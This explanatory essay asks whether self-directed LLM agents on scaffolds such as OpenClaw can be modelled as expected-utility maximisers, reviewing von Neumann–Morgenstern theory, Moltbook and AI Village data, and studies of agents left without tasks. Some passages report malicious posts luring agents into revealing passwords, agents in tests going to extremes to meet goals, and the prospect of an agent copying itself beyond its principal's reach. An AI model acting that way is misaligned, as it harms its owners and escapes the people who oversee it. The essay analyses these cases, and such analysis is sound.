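# AI agents that work for themselves, and whether they can be modelled as expected-utility maximisers

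## Agents that work for themselves, and what expected utility means

An AI agent is a computer system in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions, such as sending email, running code or paying for services. Most AI agents now in use are LLM agents, in which a large language model (LLM), the kind of model behind ChatGPT and Claude, runs inside a program that lets it act repeatedly. These agents usually work for somebody. A 2026 post on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI, calls agents that work only for themselves "freebooters" and suggests that it may make sense to model them as having utility functions. A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for the outcomes an agent prefers. Economists have long used such functions to predict what people will choose when they are unsure of the result, and people who have to deal with a freebooter would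 also want to predict its choices.

### Whom an agent serves

The word "agent" had several meanings before AI companies took it up. An estate agent acts for a client, a secret agent acts for a government but has considerable freedom in how to do it, and a free agent acts for nobody else. The adjective "agentic" can also imply either independence or obedience. The psychologist Stanley Milgram, writing about his experiments on obedience, used it for people who saw themselves as instruments of someone else's wishes. People who work on AI mostly use "agent" for a system that gets things done without waiting for instructions.

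The LessWrong post sorts human and AI agents by whom they work for and how much leeway they have to act without instructions. The table lists the post's names for the AI systems, with human counterparts in brackets.

| Works for | Little leeway | Much leeway |
|---|---|---|
| An agency | Taskbots (customer service agents) | Drop-in remote workers (secret agents) |
| A principal | Chatbots (estate agents) | Assistants (talent agents) |
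| Itself | None | Freebooters (free agents) |

A taskbot has a fixed job and a fixed set of tools, and ordinary software could often replace it. A drop-in remote worker would take over a whole position, moving between projects as an employee does. Chatbots mostly read and write text for their user, while assistants act on the user's behalf. One cell is empty, presumably because an agent with no superior has no one to restrict it.

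The post uses "principal" only for an individual client. Economists commonly use the word more broadly, for any person or organisation that an agent acts for and that can direct or stop it. A freebooter has no principal in either sense.

The post describes freebooters as agents that know what they want and act to get it, and adds, "It may even make sense to model them as possessing utility functions." The second idea is much stronger than the first, because a utility function puts an exact exchange rate on every pair of things an agent cares about. Many people want both a quiet life and an exciting career, but could not say how much of one they would give up for a little more of the other. A utility function would misdescribe them, even though they have wants.

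### What a freebooter runs on

According to the post, today's freebooters are language models inside a custom scaffold, meaning the program around the model. The scaffold preserves the model's context between sessions through an identity file and a set of memory files, and it uses a timer called a "heartbeat" to let the agent run without a human prompt. The post's examples include the agents on Moltbook, which *Import AI 443* (Clark, 2026) describes as a social network for AI agents.

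Many of those agents run on OpenClaw, open-source software that connects a language model to a user's computer and messaging apps. *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a page by the Bau Lab, a computer science group at Northeastern University that keeps several such agents, describes the files they use. SOUL.md describes the agent's personality, values and way of communicating. MEMORY.md holds whatever the agent has decided to keep from earlier sessions, and a folder of dated notes records what happened each day. AGENTS.md is an operating manual that OpenClaw inserts into the model's prompt at every turn. Its instructions are to open the identity and memory files before doing anything else. All of these files are plain text, and the agent can rewrite any of them, including SOUL.md.

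The heartbeat is a scheduled prompt. OpenClaw's documentation gives a default interval of 30 minutes, or an hour with certain ways of logging in to Anthropic's models. When the timer fires, the model gets a turn even if nobody has written to it, checks whether anything needs attention, and either acts or goes back to waiting. The Bau Lab reports that, with this equipment, its agents set up their own email by installing a bridge to a mail provider. It also reports that when a restart broke their browser, the agents found the missing libraries and wrote a startup script to prevent the problem from recurring.

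An agent can run on this kind of scaffold without being a freebooter. OpenClaw's default heartbeat instructions tell the agent to check email, the calendar, and the weather in case "your human" might go out, so the LessWrong post classes OpenClaw itself as an assistant. But the timer would keep firing if the human left. A language model retains nothing from one session to the next, so any lasting goal must come from either its training or text it rereads each session.

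### An agent with money to spend

Suppose an LLM agent on such a scaffold has its own funds, and nobody can tell it how to spend them. It can pay for a month of computing (C), pay for a research project (R), or donate to a hospital (H). When offered these outcomes in pairs, it picks H over R, R over C, and H over C.

A freebooter can like hospital donations best, because "works for itself" describes who directs the agent and leaves open who benefits. Expected utility theory doesn't require selfish preferences either. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* notes, someone can prefer giving money to charity over spending it on lavish dinners, and the theory handles that preference like any other.

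An observer who knows only the ranking can't tell whether the agent values research nearly as much as a donation or barely more than computing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* credits Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, in 1944, with the idea of finding out by offering the agent gambles. In this literature, a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. The lottery {pH, (1−p)C} yields the donation with probability p and the computing otherwise. The observer can offer the agent a choice between this lottery and R, the research project, for certain, and vary p. The agent might take the lottery at p = 0.95, take the research project at p = 0.1, and be indifferent at p = 0.6.

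That is enough to put research on a scale. Set the best outcome at 1 and the worst at 0, so that u(H) = 1 and u(C) = 0. The expected utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(L) = p₁·u(O₁) + p₂·u(O₂) + … + pₙ·u(Oₙ)

The agent finds research exactly as good as a lottery with an expected utility of 0.6·1 + 0.4·0 = 0.6, so u(R) = 0.6.

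We can use these numbers to predict a choice the agent has not yet faced. If it can have either R for certain or an even chance of H or C, it should take R, because the gamble has an expected utility of only 0.5. If the chance of H rises to 70%, it should gamble.

Those two predictions require only that the agent prefer better chances to worse ones, because it has already treated research as equal to a 60% chance of a donation. A harder test is a choice between an even chance of R or C and a 25% chance of H with C otherwise. The first has an expected utility of 0.3 and the second 0.25, so the model predicts that the agent will choose the first. This prediction also requires the agent to value research inside a gamble just as it values research on its own, which many real choosers do not do.

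### The four axioms and the theorem

An expected-utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the option with the highest probability-weighted utility, or whose choices an observer can represent that way. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked out exactly which preferences an agent must have for this to be possible. X, Y and Z stand for any lotteries, and a certain outcome counts as a lottery with one prize. In the usual notation, X ⪯ Y means the agent finds Y at least as good as X, X ≺ Y means it finds Y strictly better, and X ∼ Y means it is indifferent between them.

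| Axiom | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | X ⪯ Y or Y ⪯ X | The agent can compare any two lotteries. |
| Transitivity | If X ⪯ Y and Y ⪯ Z, then X ⪯ Z | The comparisons never run in a circle. |
| Continuity | If X ⪯ Y ⪯ Z, then {pX, (1−p)Z} ∼ Y for some p from 0 to 1 | Some mixture of the worse and the better option is exactly as good as the one in between. |
| Independence | X ⪯ Y if and only if {pX, (1−p)Z} ⪯ {pY, (1−p)Z}, for every Z and every p above 0 | Mixing the same third option into both sides does not change which is better. |

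Preferences that satisfy all four are consistent preferences.

Completeness is the axiom that people most often overlook. An agent's preferences are incomplete if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one nor finds them equally good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on decision theory asks whether anyone must be able to compare two more people learning to read with two more people living to sixty. The answer depends partly on what "prefer" means. If a preference is just a choice, an agent that has to choose satisfies Completeness automatically, because it always picks something. But a forced choice can hide a gap if a preference is a judgement that one option is better. This matters for language models, which will generally name an option when a prompt demands one.

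The need for transitivity is easier to see. If the example agent chose H over R, R over C and then C over H, no three numbers could represent its preferences, because u(H) would have to be both higher and lower than u(C).

Continuity rules out infinitely bad outcomes. If the agent always preferred a certain R to a gamble with any chance of C, however small, no probability would make it indifferent, and u(R) could not be measured. The encyclopedia's example is a gamble between losing your life and gaining $10. Many people say they would refuse it at any odds, yet the same people accept a small risk of death when they cross a road to pick up a $10 note.

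Independence has to hold in both directions. An agent might care only about H and C, and treat any chance of a donation, even 1%, as just as good as a certain one. It would satisfy the first three axioms and half of the fourth, since mixing never reverses its ranking. But no utility function fits it, because a 1% chance of H would need the same expected utility as H.

People break Independence quite reliably, as the economist Maurice Allais showed in 1953. In the encyclopedia's version, a person first chooses between $2,400 for certain and a gamble with a 33% chance of $2,500, a 66% chance of $2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing, and then between a 34% chance of $2,400 and a 33% chance of $2,500. Many people take the certain money the first time and the chance of $2,500 the second. The first choice requires that 0.34·u($2,400) be greater than 0.33·u($2,500) + 0.01·u($0), and the second requires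 that it be smaller. No utility function satisfies both, so the theory excludes some ordinary behaviour. Whether an agent has any reason to obey the axioms is a separate dispute.

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem states that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lotteries L and M, L ⪯ M exactly when EU(L) ≤ EU(M). It covers a finite set of outcomes and every lottery over them, including lotteries whose prizes are other lotteries. The agent must treat each of these compound lotteries as equal to the simple lottery that gives every outcome the same overall probability.

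The proof follows the same steps as the example. Completeness and Transitivity mean that the agent can rank the outcomes from worst to best. Continuity means that, for each outcome, there is a gamble between the best and worst outcomes that the agent finds exactly as good. The chance of the best outcome in that gamble is the original outcome's utility. Independence lets us replace each outcome in a lottery with its matching gamble. The lottery then reduces to a single gamble between the best and worst outcomes, in which the chance of the best equals the original lottery's expected utility. The agent prefers whichever lottery gives the larger chance.

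### What the numbers mean

The choice of 0 and 1 as end points was arbitrary. If we multiply every utility by 100 and add 20, the example agent has u(C) = 20, u(R) = 80 and u(H) = 120. The even gamble between H and C is now worth 70, still less than 80, and every other prediction stays the same too. In general, any function u′ = a·u + b, with a greater than zero, represents the same preferences as u, and only functions of this form do. A change that preserves only the ranking of outcomes can alter the agent's choices between gambles. For example, if u(R) falls from 0.6 to 0.4 while u(H) and u(C) stay at 1 and 0, the ranking is the same, but the agent should now take the even gamble.

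Rescaling preserves the relative size of the steps between utilities. On either scale, the step from computing up to research is one and a half times the step from research up to a donation. u(C) = 0 means only that computing ranked last of the three outcomes, not that the agent finds it worthless. If the theft of the agent's funds were added as a fourth outcome, computing would no longer rank last. Utilities also can't be compared between agents, so a second agent with the same numbers might care much more about these outcomes, or hardly at all.

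The experimenter also sets the odds in these lotteries. An agent on the open internet has to estimate the odds itself, so its choices reflect its beliefs as well as its preferences. If the example agent turned down a 70% chance of a donation in favour of research, the fitted utilities might be wrong, or the agent might suspect that the true chance was below 60%. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the theory to such cases with axioms under which preferences among actions determine both a probability for each state of the world and a utility for each outcome. His axioms require the agent to have preferences over a much larger set of imagined options, including an action that yields total bliss in every possible state of the world, even one in which a meteor has wiped out the human race.

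### Fitting the choices and computing the utilities

The example agent could pass every test with its three numbers and still contain nothing that resembles a utility function. One agent that passes might store a table of utilities and multiply them by probabilities. Another might have a line in SOUL.md that reads "donate if the chance of success is above 60%, otherwise fund research". In a third, the model might have learned from its training text how a careful philanthropist tends to decide. All three could make the same choices on gambles between H and C with R as the alternative, and the same u would represent them all.

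The three agents would behave differently in other situations. If they were offered a fourth outcome, the line in SOUL.md would give the second agent no guidance, while the agent imitating a philanthropist would still act as its training text suggests. If the line were deleted, the second agent's behaviour might change immediately, but the other two would behave as before.

The theorem proves only that the representation exists. Von Neumann and Morgenstern remarked that they had practically defined utility as the thing whose expectation it makes sense to calculate. Concluding that the agent has these utilities inside it requires a further premise, that anyone who can be represented as having such beliefs and utilities really has them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on expected utility calls this the Reality Condition. Several philosophers reject it, mainly because the same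 preferences can also be represented as those of an agent whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability and who does not maximise expected utility. In the abstract on PhilArchive of a 2011 paper, Christopher Meacham and Jonathan Weisberg go further, arguing that representation theorems cannot explain what utilities are or justify maximising their expectation.

A defender can answer that having utilities is nothing more than having the matching preferences, but must then explain why this description is more useful than its rivals. Good forecasts would be reason enough for someone who only wants to predict a freebooter's next purchase, but not for someone who wants to change what the agent does, because the table, the line of text and the trained habit each require a different intervention.

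A program can also compute expected utilities and still make choices that no utility function fits. For example, it might store utilities, multiply them by probabilities, and add a random error each time, so that it picks research over a gamble on Monday and the gamble over research on Tuesday.

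## Deciding whom an agent works for

Anyone who wants to model an agent needs to know whom it works for before recording its choices. Suppose the example agent's accounts show that it has paid for research every month for a year. If the agent chose research itself, the payments are evidence about its preferences. But if its founder sends it the name of a project each month, they are evidence about the founder, and a utility function fitted to them will stop predicting the agent's payments as soon as the founder loses interest in research.

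Four questions help determine whom an agent works for: where its goal came from, who can still revoke or override that goal, who gains when the agent meets it, and what the agent does when no one instructs it. The second question settles most cases, and the answers to the others are mainly useful as clues to who can revoke the goal.

### Where the goal came from

The origin of a goal is usually the easiest thing to check, because an observer can read the agent's prompt and its SOUL.md and find out who wrote them. The goal nearly always originates with people, since a company trained the model, somebody installed the scaffold, and somebody usually wrote the first version of the identity file. If an outside origin were enough to show that an agent worked for someone else, no AI agent could work for itself. Few people could either, since they get many of their goals from parents and teachers.

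Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper about personal AI assistants, defines an autonomous agent without regard to where its goals came from. The agent may have generated its goals itself, been built with them, or received them from a person who then gave up all authority over them. If one agent builds another and keeps no authority over it, the new agent is autonomous from its first step.

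Shiller (2026) gives more weight to origin. Shiller's *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, from the research organisation Rethink Priorities, forecasts how many AI systems with mind-like traits will exist by 2050. The forecast includes a category of "free agents", which pursue goals and interests without a defined role or explicit instructions and with little direct oversight. They might, for example, run businesses for their own benefit or campaign for their own rights. Shiller states that no true free agents exist yet, because people designed all AI systems for human purposes and still control them. Shiller expects the number of free agents to stay fairly low unless they start to reproduce, because few people have a clear reason to build one.

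Those are two separate reasons, and the one about design is weak. Suppose the founder of the example agent built it for fun, gave it money and then destroyed the only password. The founder had a human purpose, but the agent no longer serves any human. A test based on design would still never count it as working for itself. Human control is the better reason, although it can mean two things.

### Who can still revoke it

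Ferreira's test depends on a "mandate", a record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf. The principal must have created the mandate and be able to revoke it. An agent is delegated if it has a mandate in force and autonomous otherwise. The classification does not depend on how intelligent the agent is, how long it can run unattended or where its goals came from.

Ferreira distinguishes an agent's owner, who keeps it running and can switch it off, from its principal, who decides what it is supposed to do (its mandate). A software company, for example, may own an agent that takes its direction from a customer. An autonomous agent has no principal but still has an owner, and Ferreira wants that owner to be identifiable and able to shut it down. "Under human control" could therefore refer to the owner's power or the principal's. If being able to switch an agent off were enough to make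 it work for someone, only an agent that nobody could stop would be autonomous.

Suppose the founder wrote the example agent's SOUL.md, kept the login, and can change the file at any time. The agent is then delegated, even if the founder hasn't touched the file for a year. Now suppose the founder gave up the login and all authority, and the agent rents its own server. The agent is then a freebooter, even though the hosting company can cut it off for not paying, because the company has no say in whether it funds research or a hospital.

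Real cases are messier, because anyone with administrator access to a machine can usually both stop an agent and rewrite its files. Ferreira's mandate depends on entitlement, so a technician who has access but never gave the agent a job isn't its principal. Ability also matters for predicting the agent, since an edit by the technician would change its behaviour just as much as an edit by the founder. A useful list would cover everyone who can change the identity file, send messages that the agent will obey, or move its money, with a separate list for people who can only close its account with the model provider.

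The definition also classifies some systems oddly. Ferreira's example of an autonomous agent is a program that learns a game by playing against itself, while a thermostat operates under a minimal mandate because its user sets a temperature and can change it. (Ferreira calls the thermostat a delegated system, since it is too simple to be an agent.) It is hard to see why a temperature setting should count as retained authority when the researchers' ability to rewrite the program's reward does not. Ferreira answers that a setting counts only if someone uses it to give the system a task on their behalf, but researchers who train a program to win could say that they did that.

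If the game player qualifies, autonomous agents have existed for years, and Shiller's statement that there are no free agents is about a narrower kind of agent. A game player has a fixed role and can't decide to do anything except play. The freebooters of the LessWrong post are supposed to choose what to do in the wider world. Having no principal is necessary for that but not sufficient.

### Who gains

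The example agent's donations would benefit patients whether or not it had a principal, so knowing who benefits is not enough to determine whom an agent works for. The same is true of humans. A trustee may get nothing from a trust and a fund manager may get rich, though both act for others. Who benefits can still be a clue to an undisclosed principal. If an agent describes itself as independent but all its posts promote one cryptocurrency, it makes sense to find out who holds the coins.

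Looking at who gains from an agent's actions can also mislead, because a thief may profit from an agent that belongs to somebody else. 10a Labs (2026), in *When Agents Talk*, classified 228,684 posts on Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, and found that 3,378, about 1.5%, were explicitly malicious. Some tried to collect passwords, and others to get agents to install untrusted software. If an agent reads such a post and hands over its owner's password, the attacker gains, but the agent hasn't acquired a new principal. In Ferreira's scheme, text counts as an instruction only if it comes from an authenticated source with authority over the agent. Any other text is information about the situation, and an agent that obeys it has broken its mandate. An observer who didn't know about the post could easily mistake what the agent did for its own preference.

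### Acting without instructions

People often call an agent autonomous when they mean that it can finish a job without help. A self-driving car is the standard example. It chooses every turn, but Ferreira classes it as delegated because its owner sets the destination and can override the trip. The same goes for a coding agent that writes a program, runs it and fixes the errors until it works, because it too has a lot of freedom in how it does the job but can't choose whom it works for.

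An agent can start work unprompted and still be working for somebody. Ferreira describes an assistant that overhears its user agree to a colleague's request for a revised report by Friday. The assistant sees that Friday is already full, so it sets aside time earlier in the week and drafts an outline without being told to. It leaves the sending to the user because it doesn't have permission to send messages.

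The scaffold that the LessWrong post *the word agent is ambiguous* describes for freebooters doesn't settle whom an agent serves. In Ferreira's terms, an agent can act on its own initiative after a heartbeat if the timer only wakes it to assess the situation and doesn't specify what to do. But the overhearing assistant also acts on its own initiative.

In the summer of 2026, AI agents went to extremes in tests to meet goals that they had been set. Those agents were still working for their testers, because the testers had set the goals, even though they had not wanted the agents to go so far. Similarly, a salesperson who commits fraud to hit a quarterly target is still working for the company, but doing it badly. Ferreira calls this kind of failure "agency loss", in which an agent acts for a principal but departs from what the principal authorised or expected.

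An observer can learn something from such behaviour about how the agent weighs an assigned goal against the limits placed on it, but much less about what the agent would pursue with no assignment. The classification could change if an agent put itself beyond its principal's reach, for instance by copying itself to a server that nobody else could access. The LessWrong post raises a similar worry about drop-in remote workers, which might become freebooters if they were capable and misaligned enough.

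### OpenClaw, Moltbook and AI Village

An ordinary OpenClaw agent is delegated, because its user can change its instructions or remove it. If the agent edits its own SOUL.md, some of its goals may then come from the agent itself, but the user can still change them back.

Many of the Moltbook agents that the LessWrong post counts as freebooters run on the same software. They could be freebooters in principle, because whom an agent works for depends on how somebody has set it up. But joining a social network doesn't by itself remove anyone's authority over an agent. 10a Labs describes the behaviour of agents on Moltbook as "delegated agency", since people write the files that set out the agents' beliefs, personality and posting rules. That description may overstate how fixed the files are, because agents can edit them, but it fits how most people set up these agents.

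Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, tried to measure how much people steered the agents from the timing of the agents' posts. The agents typically wake every four hours or more to check the site, so an agent left alone should post at fairly regular intervals, but a person can prompt it at any time. Li used the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. For example, an account with gaps of 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours scores about 0.18. An account with two half-hour gaps, a one-hour gap and a 14-hour gap has the same average gap but scores about 1.4. Li classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1.0 as human-influenced.

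Li classified 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Li also traced six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, manifestos against humanity and a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism. None of them began with a clearly autonomous account. The phrase "my human", which many readers found striking, came from Moltbook's own instructions to agents.

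Posting times are at best a rough guide to whether a person is steering an agent. An agent may post irregularly because it only sometimes finds anything worth posting about, or because its computer went to sleep. A person can also schedule advertising to go out every four hours. Li found no link between an account's timing and how promotional its posts were, so the main support for the method is a 44-hour shutdown of the site after a security breach. But Li's account of the restart is contradictory. Li reports that irregular accounts came back first, making up 87.7% of those that posted in the first six hours, but elsewhere explains a surge of regular accounts by saying that heartbeat-driven agents resumed before human operators returned. I would trust the percentages as a description of posting habits, but not as a count of steered and unsteered agents.

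*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (2026) gives a much lower figure. Based on posting patterns and profile disclosures, it estimates that people steered 15–20% of active posters to some degree. The estimate covers the 4,217 agents left after automated spam, 58% of the posts collected, was removed. People who secretly write their agent's posts are unlikely to say so in its profile, so the true share could well be higher.

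Even an exact count of steered posts would not show who could revoke the agents' goals. If an agent posts every four hours for a month and follows a SOUL.md that its owner wrote and can change, it is autonomous by Li's measure but delegated by Ferreira's. The evidence about who has authority over the agents is clearer. According to Li, the security company Wiz found that about 17,000 human accounts operated the 1.5 million agents that Moltbook claimed, an average of 88 each. Li also reports that 474 of the 629 accounts first classed as autonomous posted nothing in the later part of the study, and suggests that people had set them up as experiments and abandoned them.

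Abandonment may be the most likely way for something like a freebooter to arise. If an owner forgets about an agent but a credit card keeps paying its bills, nobody directs it from day to day. Ferreira would still call it delegated, because the owner could come back and revoke the mandate. Meanwhile, an observer could study its choices without worrying that they reflected new instructions.

Much of the variety among agents also seems to come from the people who configure them. The blog post *Agents with agency* describes a council of fake AI venture capitalists that its author set up to advise a startup. The author found their conversations boring because the same person had configured all of them, and expects more interesting exchanges on Moltbook, where people with different mindsets set up the agents.

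AI Village, another of the LessWrong post's examples, gives several language models their own computers and a shared group chat. Its organisers have set the models goals such as raising money for charity. While the models have a goal like that, they are delegated agents, no matter how freely they choose their methods. Neither Moltbook nor AI Village gives much reason to revise Shiller's statement that true free agents don't exist yet, although a few privately run agents could be exceptions.

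### What agents do with no task

If no one sets a goal, an agent's behaviour should show more of what the model itself contributes. In *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, Szeider (2025) ran six models in a loop with no assigned task. The agent ended each cycle by writing a note to itself, which became the input for the next. It could store and search memories and send messages to a human operator, who was supposed to reply briefly and only when asked. It could not run code or do anything else outside the loop. Each model had three runs of ten cycles.

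Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. In seven, the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In four, it ran experiments on its own thinking, and in the other seven it reflected on its own nature. The table shows how the runs divided and the average number of messages each model sent to the operator.

| Model | Projects | Self-experiments | Reflection | Messages per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
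| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.3 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 8.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 | 5.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7.7 |

One o3 agent began by reviewing what it already knew about how ants find food. By the third to fifth cycles it had invented a search algorithm with "negative pheromones" that steer simulated ants away from bad routes. It then analysed a small mathematical model of the algorithm and wrote a program to test it. It couldn't run the program, so it checked for bugs by working through the code step by step. A Gemini agent predicted that it would start the next cycle by messaging the operator. Instead, it read its stored description of itself, and it spent the last cycle redesigning the experiment.

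The prompt supplied part of the goal. It told each agent that it had no external task and could do what it wanted, but also that it was "designed for continuous exploration" and had to choose what to explore. The o3 agent's stated objective was to build a knowledge base "through continuous exploration", which repeats the prompt almost word for word. The prompt also described the agent's cycles, memory and autonomy, which made its own unusual situation an obvious subject for a model with no access to the outside world.

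The operator also had some influence. When the Gemini agent asked about its purpose, the operator told it that it was there to explore without guidance, and the agent built its principles around that answer. After the operator mentioned being mortal, an Opus agent concluded that limits create meaning. The three models that sent the most messages never settled on a project. Conversation may have pushed them towards reflection, but it is equally possible that models that tend to reflect also send more messages.

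Still, all six models received the same prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain why GPT-5 always built something and Opus never did. Training is the most plausible source of that difference. Szeider ran the models at low temperature, which makes their output less random, so the consistency within each model is weaker evidence of a stable tendency than it seems. Yet Grok 4 produced all three patterns even at temperature zero. With three runs per model, it is hard to say how stable these tendencies are, and newer models may have different ones.

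No agent asked for more capabilities or tried to keep running after its session ended. That is mildly reassuring, but the agents had only ten cycles and almost no means of doing either. An agent with money and internet access would be a much better test.

These agents are also hard to classify under the definitions. The operator could end a run at any time, but the prompt assigned no task on the operator's behalf, so there was arguably no mandate to revoke. On that reading, the agents were both autonomous and owned. Shiller would presumably not count them as free, because a researcher created them to watch what they did.

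Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, looked more directly at how an agent picks its tasks. They had Qwen3-4B, a small open model, repeatedly propose a task, carry it out and save a summary to a file. Left to itself, it wrote a calculator, a password generator, a leap-year checker, a temperature converter and several programs for checking square numbers. These are standard programming exercises, and Nachkov and colleagues attribute the choices to how common such tasks are in the model's training data.

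The choices also depended heavily on the prompt. The agent explored the files around it only if the prompt encouraged exploration, and then it often got stuck reading the same ones. When it failed to record that it had finished a task, it proposed the same task again in the next run. An observer who counted its choices might mistake this repetition for a strong preference for checking square numbers. User feedback changed its next task, but the effect soon disappeared because the agent didn't save the feedback.

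The study is qualitative and its model is far weaker than those in Szeider's experiment, so larger models may not fail in the same way. Sensitivity to wording is easy to check in any agent. An observer could change a general phrase in the example agent's SOUL.md from "explore" to "be useful", keep the agent's funds and options the same, and offer it the same choice between research and a hospital donation. If its answer changes, anyone who can edit that file can change what the agent appears to want.

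## Deciding whether an LLM agent has goals at all

If changing one phrase in a file changes what an agent chooses, the agent may have no goals and may only be following its prompt. The difference matters when something unexpected happens. Suppose the example agent sends $500 to a hospital on the first of every month, and one month the hospital's payment page is down. An agent with the goal of helping the hospital should look for another way to send the money, while one that only has a habit of filling in that page will probably retry a few times and stop. The payment records up to that month would be the same either way.

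Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about what an agent needs to have a goal. Some require only that attributing the goal to the agent helps predict its behaviour, while others require something inside the agent that represents the goal.

### Goals as a way of predicting behaviour

The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed predicting a system's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, a method he called the intentional stance. An observer works out what the system should believe in its situation and what it should want, then predicts that it will act to get what it wants. In his view, if the method works reliably in many situations, the system has beliefs and goals, however it works inside.

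The method is worth using only if it predicts behaviour better than a simpler description does. "It switches the heating on below 19 degrees" predicts everything a thermostat does, so saying that the thermostat wants a warm room adds nothing. The example agent has a goal by this standard if "it wants the hospital to get money" predicts its behaviour better than "it repeats last month's payment". The two descriptions lead to different predictions when the page is down, when the hospital changes banks, or when a donor offers to match the agent's next gift.

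Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, applied a version of this standard, called interpretationism, to language models. Interpretationism treats a system's desires as the goals that its actions promote, and its beliefs as whatever would have to be true for those actions to promote them. Goldstein and Levinstein thought the main question was whether a model's outputs are stable enough for goals to be the best explanation. Models' behaviour in games suggested that their outputs might be stable enough, but the evidence was inconclusive.

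Agents provide more behaviour to study than chatbots do. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), an article about legal liability for AI agents, gives the example of an agent organising a poetry reading. The agent has to choose a venue, decide whom to invite and deal with clashing schedules, all of which its user may never have thought about. If one approach fails, it tries another. Arbel and colleagues consider behaviour like this enough to treat the agent as having goals, without claiming that it is conscious.

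Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objects that the intentional stance works only for someone who already knows which goals a system is likely to have. We can guess that a stranger at a bus stop wants a bus, but we know much less about the likely goals of a neural network with a trillion parameters. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes a starting point suggested by Goldstein and the philosopher Harvey Lederman, who expect a language model to be helpful, honest and harmless, because its developer trained it to be, and also to pursue any goals in its prompt. A freebooter has no user to help, so we would have to base our predictions mostly on its SOUL.md.

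Ngo also objects to defining goals by utility functions, because almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. The earlier agent, which takes research on Monday and a gamble on Tuesday, has no utility function over donations, research and computing. But if an outcome can include which option the agent took and on which day, its choices perfectly fit a function that assigns 1 to "research on Monday" and "gamble on Tuesday", and 0 to everything else. We can't use that function to predict what the agent will do on Wednesday. A good fit is therefore evidence of a goal only if the observer decides beforehand what counts as an outcome.

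Both approaches also have trouble with agents that pursue a goal badly. If the example agent sends its donation to a scammer whose name resembles the hospital's, an observer who looks only at results might conclude that it wanted to pay the scammer. Ngo addresses this by looking at how the agent reached its decision.

### Goals as something inside the agent

Realists about goals hold that an agent has a goal only if it has an internal state that represents the goal and helps cause its actions. In an LLM agent, the easiest place to look for such a state is the memory files. *AI Wellbeing* (Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) argues that language agents have beliefs and desires by Jerry Fodor's standard, which requires representations that affect behaviour. If SOUL.md contains the sentence "Help the hospital", the sentence represents a goal and changes what the agent does, so it seems to count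 as such a state.

A goal written in an agent's files may not be enough to show that the agent has a desire. A shopping list with "milk" on it leads someone to buy milk, but the desire for milk is the shopper's. Similarly, a sentence in SOUL.md does nothing until a model reads it. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini accept that some philosophers could deny that such agents have desires because their internal workings are so unlike a human's.

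Researchers can also examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They use a probe, a small program trained to read a particular fact from those numbers. Goldstein and Levinstein describe a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Probes could identify from its activations whether each square was black, white or blank, with an error rate of 1.7%. Editing those activations changed the moves the model predicted, so the model was using them.

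A representation of a board is more like a belief than a goal. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) looked for something closer to a desire. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, and scored each task based on the choices. They trained a probe to predict these scores from the models' activations. On new tasks, its predictions correlated with the scores at about 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

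The probe measures activations along one direction, which Gilg and colleagues call the preference vector. In Gemma, they added this vector to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. The model chose a given task about 1% or 99% of the time, depending on which task's activations they added the vector to. A random vector of the same size had no effect. This is good evidence of an internal state that tracks how much the model favours a task and drives its choice. But preferring one of two tasks in a prompt falls far short of pursuing a goal for months.

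There is also evidence that LLMs make short plans. Beckmann and Butlin describe an experiment in which researchers gave Claude a line about a man grabbing a carrot and asked for a second line that rhymed with "grab it". A representation of "rabbit" became active before Claude started the second line, and Claude then ended the line with that word.

A stricter realist standard comes from work on mesa-optimisation by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimiser if it searches internally through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective it represents explicitly. A mesa-optimiser is a trained model that is itself an optimiser, and its objective may differ from the one its developers trained it on.

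The example agent could be an optimiser by this definition even if its model is not. The scaffold might have the model write five plans, score each by how much it would help the hospital, and carry out the best. Ngo finds the definition unclear because it is hard to say what, if anything, a human brain represents explicitly. He adds that it doesn't distinguish planners from much simpler optimisers such as gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that adjusts a neural network during training.

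### Ngo's six criteria

Ngo distinguishes what an agent's designers selected it to do from what the agent itself wants. Evolution gave ants instincts that keep a colony running, but an ant doesn't have to understand or care about the colony. An agent needs six abilities to have goals of its own in the full sense, and each comes in degrees.

| Criterion | What it requires | A sign of it in the example agent |
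|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness | It understands that it is part of the world and affects it. | It allows for what a donation will do to its own funds. |
| Planning | It considers many courses of action, including long ones. | It compares several research projects before paying for one. |
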